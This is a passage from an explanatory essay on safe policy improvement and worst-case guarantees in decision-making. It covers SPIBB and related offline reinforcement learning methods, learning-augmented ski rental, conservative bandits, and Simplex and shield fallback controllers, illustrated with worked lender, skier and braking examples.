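The error also spreads to earlier decisions. Suppose the lender is considering £100 loans to a group of applicants, of whom 40% will miss a payment and the rest will repay £110. If the lender expects to recover £90 from each missed payment, the average return is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = £102, and the loans look profitable, but the true average return is £82. Even with thousands of records of such applicants, the lender may make the loans because three lucky sales raised its estimate of what it can recover.

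Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in a simple test, in which a program must get from one corner of a 5-by-5 grid to the opposite one. Even with large datasets, the standard method sometimes learned terrible policies, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice. When the researchers collected the data with purely random moves, every action appeared often, and 100 trips across the grid were enough to make the standard method safe.

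### Copying the baseline where data are thin

The count rule described earlier, which copies the old policy wherever records are few, is Laroche and colleagues' Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB). In a sequence of decisions, the value of an action also depends on what the policy does later, so the method works in rounds:

1. Estimate from the records how likely each action is to lead from one state (a situation the program can be in) to another, and what reward it brings.
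2. Starting from the baseline policy, calculate the value of every action in the estimated model.
3. In each state, apply the count rule with a threshold of n records, giving all the probability that is free to move to the action with the highest value among those with enough records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

With a threshold of 10, the lender must keep selling 3% of its missed-payment debts, and it restructures the other 97%. This recovers £59.40 on average, £6 more than the old policy. The lucky sales still inflate the lender's estimate, but only to £60.90. With that estimate, loans to the risky applicants appear to return about £90 per £100, so the lender turns those applicants down.

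If selling did bring in £90, this caution would cost the lender about £29 per debt. The loss need not be permanent, because the new policy still sells as often as the old one did. After about 230 more missed payments, the lender should have ten sales on record and can then base its decisions on the estimate.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser version, which can reduce the use of an action with too few records but not increase it. If the three sales had brought in only £20 each, the strict version would still sell 3% of the debts, while the looser one would stop selling them. The looser version has no guarantee, since three bad sales can be bad luck too. It still did better than the strict version on the grid, both on average and in the worst trials. A sensible baseline usually has a reason for avoiding an action, so dropping its rare actions tends to help. When the data came from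 random moves, the strict version did slightly better.

### What the guarantee promises

For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true gain ≥ predicted gain − (4V / (1 − γ)) × √[(2/n) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)].

The true gain is how much better the new policy performs than the baseline in the real environment. The predicted gain is the same difference in the estimated model. It can't be negative, because the baseline is one of the policies the method is free to choose. The rest of the formula is an allowance for error:

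- V is the largest value, positive or negative, that a policy can have.
- γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With γ at 0.95, 1/(1 − γ) is 20, which is roughly how many steps ahead matter.
- n is the threshold, S the number of states and A the number of actions.
- δ is the accepted chance that the records are so unrepresentative that the promise fails.

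The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes a threshold four times as high. Because of the term 2^S, the threshold must also grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. The guarantee covers only the error from having too few records, not the error from changes in the environment since they were collected.

A useful guarantee can require a very high threshold. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) calculated the threshold for Wet Chicken, a toy problem with 25 states and 5 actions. A boat gets more reward the closer it floats to a waterfall, but starts again if it goes over. The baseline policy scores 29.5 and the best possible policy scores 43.1. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the new policy will score no more than 8 points below the baseline, SPIBB needs a threshold of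 1,832,114 records for each combination of state and action. Covering all 125 combinations would take about 229 million records.

When the same researchers tuned SPIBB for performance, they chose a threshold of 7. The formula then allows for an error of about 4,000 points, on a problem where no policy can score more than 80. The proof is therefore a reason to think that copying the baseline is a sensible design, but it gives no meaningful guarantee at the thresholds people use in practice.

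### Average trials and worst trials

The evidence for SPIBB therefore comes mostly from experiments. Researchers repeat the procedure many times with fresh data and look at the worst trials as well as the average, since a lender or a hospital gets only one dataset.

On the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 trials for each setting. The standard method beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of trials fell far below the baseline. The looser version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1%. The strict version did too, except for slight losses when both the threshold and the dataset were very small.

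They then generated random problems with 50 states and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, the standard method was safe, and it did better than SPIBB on small datasets. Almost any change improves a policy that bad, so copying it mainly misses chances to improve. When the baseline was nine-tenths of the way to the best policy, only the SPIBB methods were safe. They counted a policy as safe if it fell below the baseline by up to half the distance between the baseline and the best policy. With a baseline this strong, a policy at that limit is still 85% of the way from random to best.

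A harder test is a simulated helicopter that must land near a target. Its position and speed vary continuously, so no state recurs exactly and counting is impossible. The researchers instead get a rough count by adding up how similar each recorded state is to the current one, and they use a neural network to estimate the values. The guarantee no longer applies. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) gives the fullest results, from 1,000 datasets of each size. Scores run from −1 to 10. The table includes a softer version of SPIBB and a method that penalises uncertain actions, both described below.

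| | 3,000 records: average | 3,000 records: lowest 1% below | 10,000 records: average | 10,000 records: lowest 1% below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Double-DQN (standard method) | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| Penalised rewards | 0.37 | −0.99 | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| SPIBB | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |

With 10,000 records, SPIBB beat the baseline in 99% of trials, while Double-DQN did so in only 8%, even though it includes a correction for overestimated values. With 3,000 records, SPIBB beat the baseline in 93% of trials, and its worst policies performed clearly worse than the baseline.

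The penalty method is the one that would look better than it is if judged only by its average score. With 10,000 records, that average was close to SPIBB's, but one trial in a hundred scored below 0.23.

### A softer limit, and a guarantee that failed

A threshold treats 9 records and 11 records as entirely different. Soft-SPIBB, which Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaces the threshold with a budget. In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

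Σ e(a) × |π(a) − π_b(a)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions a, π_b is the baseline policy and e(a) is an error estimate proportional to 1/√(count). Moving probability towards a rarely tried action uses up the budget faster.

If e(a) is exactly 1/√(count) and the lender has a budget of 0.1, it can move 34 percentage points of its decisions from waiting to restructuring, or 14 points from waiting to selling. Selling still looks so profitable that the lender chooses the second option. It now sells 17% of the debts on the basis of three cases, and recovers £1.40 less per debt than before. The original SPIBB would have prevented this. But the softer version can benefit from a good action that has few records, and in the tests by Nadjahi and colleagues it beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst trials.

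They also claimed a guarantee for it, which assumed that the uncertainty at the next step would, on average, be less than 1/γ times the uncertainty at the current one, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues found a simple case that breaks this assumption, in which one state leads at random to either of two others. If the records contain 100 visits to the first state, they contain about 50 to each of the others, so the uncertainty grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. With γ at 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only about 1.05. On the random problems from the original tests, with any γ above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held throughout.

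Their repair adds the condition that, in every state, the new policy must favour actions that did at least as well as the baseline's, judged by the rewards that actually followed in the records. This restores a guarantee but slightly reduces performance. On Wet Chicken, they set the budget so that the policy should lose no more than 8 points. The loss stayed within that limit in all 10,000 trials, but the policies barely improved. With 10,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of trials averaged 29.7, against 29.5 for the baseline. With a million steps, they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper formula for the error.

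Soft-SPIBB may still be a good method despite the failed proof. In the same paper, the best performer in the SPIBB family was another version with no guarantee, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. So far, the versions with proofs have tended to perform a little worse than those without.

### When nobody wrote the baseline down

SPIBB requires the probability that the baseline policy chooses each action in each state. A hospital has records of which treatments its doctors chose, but not these probabilities. Simão and colleagues estimate them from how often each action appears in the records. For example, if doctors chose a treatment in 30% of recorded visits to a state, its estimated probability in that state is 30%.

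Their guarantee then needs an additional allowance for error,

(2R / (1 − γ)) × √[(3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2T)],

where R is the largest reward, T is the number of recorded trajectories (complete sequences of decisions, such as one patient's whole treatment) and 2δ′ is the extra chance of failure. Raising the threshold does nothing to reduce this allowance. More records per patient don't help either, because later states in a sequence depend on earlier ones. For a problem with 50 states, 4 actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ at 0.95, getting the allowance down to 0.1 would take about 49 million trajectories with δ′ at 0.05.

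The experiments again look much better than the theory. On the helicopter task with 10,000 records, a neural network's copy of the baseline scored only 1.88, compared with 2.27 for the original. SPIBB built on that copy still averaged 2.97 and beat the true baseline in 97% of trials. With 3,000 records, it beat the true baseline in only 58% of trials, because it often falls back on the copy, which is a poor imitation of the policy that people trusted.

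### Testing the whole policy first

Another approach is to learn a policy without constraints, then test it before using it. In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence policy improvement, which learns a policy from one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate a figure that the policy's true performance very probably exceeds. The method deploys the policy only if that figure is higher than the baseline's performance. In the version that Laroche and colleagues tested, the candidates also include mixtures of the learned policy and the old one.

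The difficulty is that the old policy produced the test records. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving more weight to records that the new policy would have produced more often. Suppose the lender wants to test "always sell" on 50 of its 100 records. The old policy sold 3% of the time, so each sale gets a weight of 1/0.03, about 33, and every other record gets zero. The estimated recovery per £100 of debt is then £60 times the number of sales among the 50, so it could be £0, £60, £120 or £180. In every case the lower bound is below the old policy's £53.40, and the lender rightly rejects "always sell".

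But the test also rejects "always restructure", even though that policy is better. Even if every restructured loan recovered exactly £60, the 95% lower bound from 50 records would be about £41. Raising the bound above £53.40 would take nearly 400 test records. SPIBB makes almost the same change with the original 100 records, but without the same assurance about the result.

Longer sequences make the problem far worse because the weights multiply. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the sequence gets a weight of about 3,300. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Laroche and colleagues found that the method worked best on the grid with a confidence level of 10%, which is too low to give much assurance that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

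It needs no model of the environment and can evaluate any policy, however it was produced, even where states never recur, but the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one takes. When data are scarce, it keeps the old policy everywhere, whereas SPIBB can improve the policy in one well-recorded state and leave it unchanged in the rest.

### Penalising uncertain values

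Pessimism means judging an option by a low plausible value instead of its average estimated value. The same idea appears in attempts to stop language models from exploiting errors in learned reward models. For a single decision, a short argument shows why it works. Let v(a) be the true value of action a and v̂(a) the estimate, and suppose that every estimate is within u(a) of the truth. Choose the action c with the highest v̂ − u. Then, for any other action a,

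v(c) ≥ v̂(c) − u(c) ≥ v̂(a) − u(a) ≥ v(a) − 2u(a).

With the uncertainty penalty, the chosen action c is worse than any alternative a by at most 2u(a), twice the uncertainty about the alternative. This possible loss is small if the old policy often took a. Without the penalty, the possible loss is u(a) + u(c), and c may be the action with the fewest records.

Jin, Yang and Wang extended this to sequences of decisions in a 2021 paper, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* They showed that the loss relative to the best policy is at most twice the total uncertainty along the best policy's path. The records therefore need to cover only good behaviour, though nobody can check whether they do without knowing the best policy. If the records never show good behaviour, the bound is too loose to be useful.

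Conservative Q-learning, from Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine in 2020, makes a neural network's value estimates pessimistic without counting how often each action appears in the records. During training it lowers the estimated values of actions the network currently rates highly and raises those of recorded actions. When data is scarce, this tends to keep the policy close to recorded behaviour, including its mistakes.

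The penalty method in the helicopter table is simpler. It subtracts κ/√(count) from each reward, and the result depends heavily on κ. In the lender's case, selling still looks best if κ is below about 73. Between 73 and 283 the lender restructures, which is the right choice, and above 283 it waits, only because waiting has the most records. On the grid, the useful range was narrow. A κ of 0.003 worked very well on average, but 0.002 made almost no difference, and with 0.004 the program stayed away from the goal. Under a still more cautious method, which judges each policy by the worst environment consistent with the data, the program stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and never tried to reach the goal.

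SPIBB avoids this failure by design, because when its estimates are uncertain it does what the baseline did, and the baseline at least reaches the goal. In the tests by Scholl and colleagues, methods that penalise uncertain values generally had the best average performance, while methods that restrict the policy generally did best in the worst 1% of trials, especially with little data. Restriction looks like the better choice for a single policy that would be hard to withdraw, though someone who will train many policies and can discard the bad ones might reasonably prefer penalties.

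### Needing less data

Recent work on SPIBB has not closed the gap between theory and practice. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) still call the counts needed for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large", and they use thresholds of 3 and 7.

Pooling records can reduce how many are needed. For example, if the chance of slipping is the same in every square of an icy grid, a slip in one square is evidence about all of them. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, add up the counts of all state-action combinations known to follow the same probabilities. In two of their five test problems, this gave the same performance with less than a hundredth of the data. They also remove actions that could not be best under any probabilities, which helped about as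 much in some other problems.

With sharing, one unlucky estimate distorts many decisions at once. In three of the five problems, some of the worst trials fell below the baseline, and by more than with ordinary SPIBB. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses and kept the gain in efficiency. All the losses were within the guaranteed limit, but in one problem, a taxi simulation, that limit is nearly 2,900 points.

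Galesloot and colleagues address a different weakness of SPIBB, which guarantees only that the new policy will be about as good as the baseline. If the baseline is dangerous, the new policy may be too. The researchers use the records to estimate a range for each probability in the environment, and from these ranges they calculate the highest plausible chance that an action will end in disaster. If that chance is above a set limit, the method forbids the action, even if the baseline often took it, and divides the forbidden action's probability among the permitted ones. This requires knowing which states are disasters and which transitions are possible.

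In their largest test, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of trials with this shield were better than the average trial without it, at every dataset size. The comparison probably overstates the shield's benefit, because the baselines in these tests moved at random at least half the time, which left a lot of danger to remove. A well-run hospital or lender would have less to gain. The shield could also be too cautious when data were scarce. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but did not reach the other side.

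## What is the least performance that a worst-case guarantee must give up?

The guarantees for SPIBB, the method that copies the old policy where records are few, are too loose to show how much performance must be given up for safety. Researchers have worked out the exact amount for some simpler problems. The best-known example is ski rental, in which a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them once for B, but doesn't know how many days the season will last. A company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to pay for cloud servers as it uses them or reserve them for a year.

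Suppose a skier can rent for 1 a day or buy for B. If she knew the season's length, she would rent for a season shorter than B days and otherwise buy on the first day, so the lowest possible cost is the smaller of the season's length and B. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for B − 1 days and buy on day B. If B is 10, she pays at most 9 + 10 = 19, when she could have paid 10 with hindsight, a ratio of 1.9. No other buying day has a better worst case. If she buys on day 5 and the season ends that day, she pays 14 instead of 5. If she waits until after day 10 to buy, she pays more than 19, while the cost with hindsight is still 10. As B grows, the best ratio approaches 2.

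Suppose a model forecasts the length of the season. *Consistency* is the highest ratio of the skier's cost to the hindsight cost when the forecast is right. *Robustness* is the highest ratio across all forecasts and seasons. Lower is better for both.

### A rule with a trust parameter

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) gives a rule with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The skier buys on day λB if the forecast is at least B days and on day B/λ if it is shorter, with both days rounded up. The consistency is at most 1 + λ and the robustness at most 1 + 1/λ. When λ is near 0, the skier trusts the forecast, and when λ is 1, she follows the simple rule.

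With B = 10 and λ = 0.5, if the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys on day 5 and pays 4 + 10 = 14 in total. If the forecast is right, the hindsight cost is 10 and the ratio is 1.4. If the season ends on day 5, the hindsight cost is 5 and the ratio is 2.8. If the forecast is for a short season, she waits until day 20 to buy. She pays nothing extra if that forecast is right, but she pays 29 instead of 10 if the season lasts 20 days or more.

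| Cost ratio with B = 10 | Long forecast, right | Long forecast, worst season | Short forecast, right | Short forecast, worst season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast fully | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | No limit |
| λ = 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Ignore the forecast | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

A skier who fully trusts the forecast either buys skis on day 1 or never buys them. She may therefore pay 10 for a season that lasts one day, or keep renting however long the season lasts.

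With λ at 0.5, the skier pays 4 more than the hindsight cost even when a long forecast is right, much as a bank pays an overcharge when a floor binds on an accurate model. Compared with ignoring a long forecast, she pays 5 less when it is right and at most 9 more when it is wrong. So after long forecasts the rule saves her money on average if more than 9/14 of them, or about 64%, are right, even if every wrong one costs her the full 9.

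A newer version, in Kim and Fan (2026), *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, more closely resembles a capital floor. The model gives a probability for every possible season length, and the skier calculates the buying day with the lowest expected cost. If that day is earlier than λB, she buys on day λB instead, and if it is later than B/λ, she buys on day B/λ. The lower limit works like φb, with the simple rule's buying day as the benchmark. In the example, the buying day can be anywhere from 5 to 20, and the skier never pays more than 1 + 1/λ − 1/B = 2.9 times the hindsight cost, even if somebody chose the probabilities to mislead her.

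Some range of this kind is unavoidable. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) points out that if the skier can buy at any moment, her cost stays within r times the hindsight cost only if she buys between B/(r − 1) and B(r − 1). For r = 3 and B = 10, the range is again 5 to 20.

### Why no rule can do better

Suppose the forecast is 100 days and the skier insists on paying at most 14 if it is right. Each day of renting adds 1 to her cost, so she must buy by day 5. If she buys on day 5 and the season ends that day, she has paid 14 instead of 5, or 2.8 times as much. Buying earlier makes the worst-case ratio higher. For example, if she buys on day 4 and the season ends that day, she has paid 13 instead of 4. The 2.8 in the table is therefore the lowest worst-case ratio she can guarantee. Watching the snow doesn't help,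 because a season that will end that evening looks the same as a long one until then.

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give the general form of this argument. With a consistency of 1 + λ, the skier must buy by day λB + 1 after a long forecast, so the robustness is at least

1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1),

which approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows. The rule with the trust parameter reaches this limit.

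Choosing the buying day at random gives a better trade-off. For λ = 0.5 and a large B, a randomised rule from Kumar and colleagues has a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.54, compared with 1.5 and 3 for a fixed day. Wei and Zhang proved that this trade-off is also optimal. A randomised rule with a robustness of γ can't have a consistency below γ × ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)), which is about 1.22 for γ = 3. But these ratios use the average cost over the random draws, so an unlucky draw can cost more, and they hold only if the season's length doesn't depend on the draw.

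The performance that must be given up varies a lot between problems. Wei and Zhang also study a computer that must finish n jobs of unknown length and keep the sum of their finishing times low. If it shares its time equally among the unfinished jobs, the sum is never more than 2 − 2/(n + 1) times the minimum. If it must achieve the minimum whenever forecasts of the job lengths are right, its worst case can be n times the minimum. With 100 jobs, the worst-case ratio therefore rises from 1.98 to 100. If the sum may exceed the minimum by 1% when the forecasts are right, the lower bound on the worst-case ratio drops from 100 to 3.8. Wei and Zhang don't show that any method reaches 3.8, but giving up the first 1% of performance may improve the worst case far more than giving up any further 1%.

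For forecasts in the form of probabilities, *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) measures extra cost instead of ratios. If the extra cost is only of order √B when the probabilities are right, it must be able to reach order B log B when they are wrong. Ignoring the forecast never costs more than B − 1 extra, so using it raises the worst-case extra cost by a factor of only order log B. That seems a reasonable risk if the forecast is usually good.

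All these lower bounds concern the hardest forecasts, and a rule that is optimal for those can still do worse than necessary on others. Suppose the forecast is 11 days. Buying on day 5 gives a ratio of 1.4 if the forecast is right and 2.8 at worst. Renting for 11 days and buying on day 12 costs 11 if the forecast is right and 21 at worst, which lowers the ratios to 1.1 and 2.1. After a short forecast, buying on day 10 instead of day 20 adds no cost if the forecast is right and lowers the worst ratio from 2.9 to 1.9. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, design rules that cannot be improved in this way for any forecast. For the most favourable forecasts and a large B, the product of the two ratios falls by a factor of (1 + 1/λ)/2, which is 1.5 when λ is 0.5.

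### Rules that fail after small errors

Under the plan for the 11-day forecast, a one-day error can nearly double what the skier pays. If the season lasts 12 days, the skier buys on the last day and pays 21 instead of 11.

Researchers call a rule *brittle* if an arbitrarily small forecast error can lead to its worst case. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, found that the original rule by Kumar and colleagues isn't brittle. The skier's extra cost grows by at most 1 + λ for each day of error. A variant that buys on day 10 after a short forecast is less smooth. With B = 10 and λ = 0.5, any error raises its worst average ratio from 1.5 to about 1.7, because a season of almost exactly 10 days then gets a short forecast about half the time, and the skier pays for nearly ten days of rent as well as the skis. However, the variant does better on average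 when errors are large.

A more extreme case is the search for an object on a long straight road when the searcher knows neither its distance nor its direction. Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to go back and forth, doubling the distance each time, which keeps the total walk to at most 9 times the distance to the object. With a forecast, the searcher can time the turns so that one of them falls exactly on the forecast spot. At one setting of the method, this reduces the walk to 3 times the distance when the forecast is right and keeps the worst case at 9 times. But if the object lies one step beyond the forecast spot, the searcher turns back just before reaching it, walks a long way in the other direction and returns, for a total walk close to 9 times the distance.

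Benomar and Perchet fix this by aiming a random distance past the forecast spot. With a moderate amount of randomness, the average ratio is at most 4 when the forecast is right and 4.24 when it is 1% too short, and the worst case is still 9. Real forecasts are almost never exact, so this rule is much better than the supposedly optimal one.

In some problems, every optimal rule is brittle. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite a proof of this for contract scheduling, where a system must have a usable answer ready whenever somebody interrupts it. For such problems, the consistency figure gives almost no information about performance in practice.

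### A learner with a budget

The skier gets her forecast from outside, but learners often have to find out what works by trying it. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picks. Its *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always picking the best option. A standard learner tries every option at first and may lose a lot. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new website designs but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time.

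The constraint requires the learner's total reward, at every moment, to be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned by then. Any reward above this minimum is the learner's budget for experiments. Playing the baseline adds to the budget, and experiments can use it up.

Suppose the lender now handles missed payments one at a time and is free to experiment. Its baseline is to wait, which recovers £50 per £100 on average, and α is 0.1. Each wait adds £5 to the budget. A trial that recovers nothing uses up £45, so the lender must wait nine times to cover one such trial. Selling a debt recovers £40 on average and uses up £5. Restructuring recovers £60 and adds £15, so once the lender discovers restructuring, it no longer needs to wait.

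The lender doesn't know these averages beforehand, so Conservative UCB, the algorithm by Wu and colleagues, estimates a plausible range for each option's average. It selects the option with the highest plausible average as the proposed trial. It then checks the budget using the lowest plausible averages for that trial and all earlier ones. If the budget could fall below zero, it plays the baseline instead.

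### What a smaller α costs

Over n rounds with K options besides the baseline, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and L grows with the logarithm of n. The first term is the usual cost of learning and the second is the price of the guarantee. A simpler method builds the whole budget before it tries anything, and its regret bound is the usual cost multiplied by about 1/(αμ₀). That factor is 20 for the lender.

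Wu and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm that meets the constraint, there are problems where the expected regret is at least the larger of

K/((16e + 8)αμ₀) and √(Kn/(16e + 8)).

Apart from L and constant factors, this matches the upper bound. In both, the loss due to the guarantee is inversely proportional to α. With K = 4, μ₀ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the second expression is 28. The first is 1.6 when α is 10%, 16 when it is 1% and 155 when it is 0.1%. On these figures, the guarantee could add almost no loss until α is well below 1%.

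The upper bound is far less encouraging. Wu and colleagues tested a problem with a baseline of 0.5, one option at 0.6 and three at 0.4. With 10,000 rounds and α at 10%, their detailed formula bounds the extra regret at about 5,400, even with the tighter of the two confidence ranges they suggest. Always choosing the baseline would lose only 1,000. The two bounds agree on how the extra regret changes with α, but they don't give a useful estimate of its size.

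With α at 10%, the lender must wait 9 times before it can afford one trial that recovers nothing. It must wait 99 times at 1% and 999 times at 0.1%. Restructuring would recover £10 more than waiting, so the lender forgoes £90, £990 and £9,990 by waiting. With α at 0.01%, 10,000 waits give it a budget of £50, which covers one failed trial.

In the simulations, Conservative UCB with α at 10% eventually did nearly as well as a learner with no constraint. A method that had to meet the constraint only in the last round had low regret but violated it early on. The lower bound is the same for both kinds of constraint, so it doesn't reflect the performance lost in practice by meeting the constraint in every round. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) studies constraints checked at only some rounds and finds that they add less regret when there are fewer checkpoints.

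Wu and colleagues' main guarantee concerns average rewards and holds with high probability, but a company with debts to pay may need the actual money every time. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) uses a simpler check: the learner experiments only if it would still meet the constraint after earning nothing from the next trial. It then never breaks the constraint, and the extra regret eventually stops growing. This requires a baseline whose reward is fixed or always within a known range. The lender's waiting policy wouldn't qualify if some borrowers never paid anything back, because waiting could then recover nothing.

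### When one trial changes what comes next

In a bandit problem, a failed trial lowers only that trial's reward, but in reinforcement learning it can also leave the learner in a worse state. Suppose a shop manager tries ordering very little stock and starts the next month with empty shelves. The usual ordering rule will then earn less than it would have with full shelves. Returning to the baseline may therefore not rebuild the budget, at least for a while.

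*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compares the learner with a baseline followed from the start, so the damage from reaching a bad state counts against the learner. The comparison uses expected rewards because even the best policy can fall behind the baseline through bad luck. Before each new stretch of decisions, the algorithm makes a low estimate of the total reward from its past policies and the proposed one, with a deduction for the states in which each might start. If this total is too low, the algorithm follows the baseline for the whole stretch.

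Over T steps, the algorithm may have to follow the baseline for about order √T steps, whereas in the bandit problem that number grows only logarithmically. The total regret is still of order √T, the same as without the constraint. If the problem restarts from the same state at regular intervals, the number of intervals in which the algorithm must use the baseline is again only logarithmic, because a bad state can last only until the next restart.

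In a test on a stock-control problem, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. The constrained learner met the condition throughout, while a standard learner broke it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. The constrained learner took longer than the standard learner to improve on the baseline, and longer still when α was smaller.

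The proof for problems without restarts assumes that every policy, however bad, eventually gets from any state to any other. This holds for a manager who can always restock, but not when a shop can go bankrupt or a patient can die. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases in which people most want a guarantee.

For problems with restarts, *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) reports an earlier result in which the extra regret is proportional to

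Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is how far the baseline is below the best policy and κ is the tolerated loss per episode. If the baseline is already the best policy, the guarantee costs nothing. If κ is much smaller than Δ₀, the price is close to 1/κ, so halving the tolerated loss doubles it. That constraint applies to the running total, which lets a learner spend the savings from many good episodes on one terrible one. The 2023 paper studies a stricter version that applies to each episode.

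### Forecasts from someone with a stake

The robustness guarantee in ski rental holds for every possible forecast, including a deliberate lie. Suppose a ski shop always forecasts a long season. With λ at 0.5, the shop can't make the skier buy before day 5, and she never pays more than 2.8 times the hindsight cost. But if ten seasons in a row last five days each, she pays 140 in total, when ignoring the shop would have cost her 50. The guarantee holds in each season, but the rule doesn't make her trust the shop less after the first few.

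The theorems don't include the shop's motives, so the skier can't use them to predict how often it will lie or to choose λ. Results about average cost need an assumption about accuracy. For example, Benomar and Perchet show that the skier can keep her average cost within 1.35 times the hindsight cost if, for every length of season, the forecast is on the right side of B at least 90% of the time. A shop that lies only when the season will last five days would violate this assumption. The skier could check whether at least 64% of the shop's past forecasts of a long season were right, but the shop could start lying afterward.

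Wu and colleagues also study conservative bandits when an adversary chooses the rewards of every option except the baseline. The constraint still holds, but their bound on the reward lost to it grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α, so cutting α from 10% to 1% makes the bound about 100 times as large. They don't know whether a better algorithm or proof could avoid this faster growth.

Even this adversary can't falsify the records. The learner always observes its actual reward, and the budget depends on that. But a manager at the lender who favours selling debts could record a sale at £90 when it brought in £40. The budget would then show a gain of £45 instead of a loss of £5, and the lender would run trials it can't afford.

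## When should a running system hand control to a simple fallback?

In a car, the fallback has to take over while it can still prevent a crash, because braking too late fails however good the brakes are. A bandit learner, by contrast, can go back to its baseline after any bad trial.

In the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in a 2001 article, a decision module chooses when to switch from the unverified high-performance controller to the verified simple one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which satisfy all the safety constraints now, from *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can keep them satisfied indefinitely. A car heading towards a wall at 70 km/h from one metre away is in an admissible state because it has not yet crashed, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

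### Braking in time

The simplest fallback for a vehicle is to brake as hard as possible. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) works out the recoverable states for a rover with this fallback. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), where a is the maximum deceleration. A state is recoverable if that distance plus a safety margin fits into the gap ahead.

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 8 m/s² and must stop at least 2 m before it. Stopping takes 20²/16 = 25 m, so the car needs a gap of 27 m. The decision module calculates ten times a second where the next command would take the car.

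At a gap of 29.5 m, the learned controller issues a command to hold the car's speed. The module accepts the command because it would leave a gap of 27.5 m. A tenth of a second later, the controller issues the same command, which would now leave only 25.5 m. The module rejects it and brakes, and the car stops 2.5 m from the obstacle.

If the module had checked only the current gap of 27.5 m, it would have accepted that command too, and the car would have stopped 0.5 m from the obstacle. If it had switched to the fallback half a second late, the car would have hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s (39 km/h). The test applies whatever the reason for the bad command, just as a capital floor applies whatever the reason for a low estimate.

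### Changing single actions

A shield replaces only the unsafe action, which is less drastic than a full handover in response to one bad command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a learner that controls the inlet valve of a heated water tank with the goal of saving energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay in that position for at least three seconds.

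If the learner opened the valve at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. For a similar reason, it makes the learner let water in when the level is below 4 litres.

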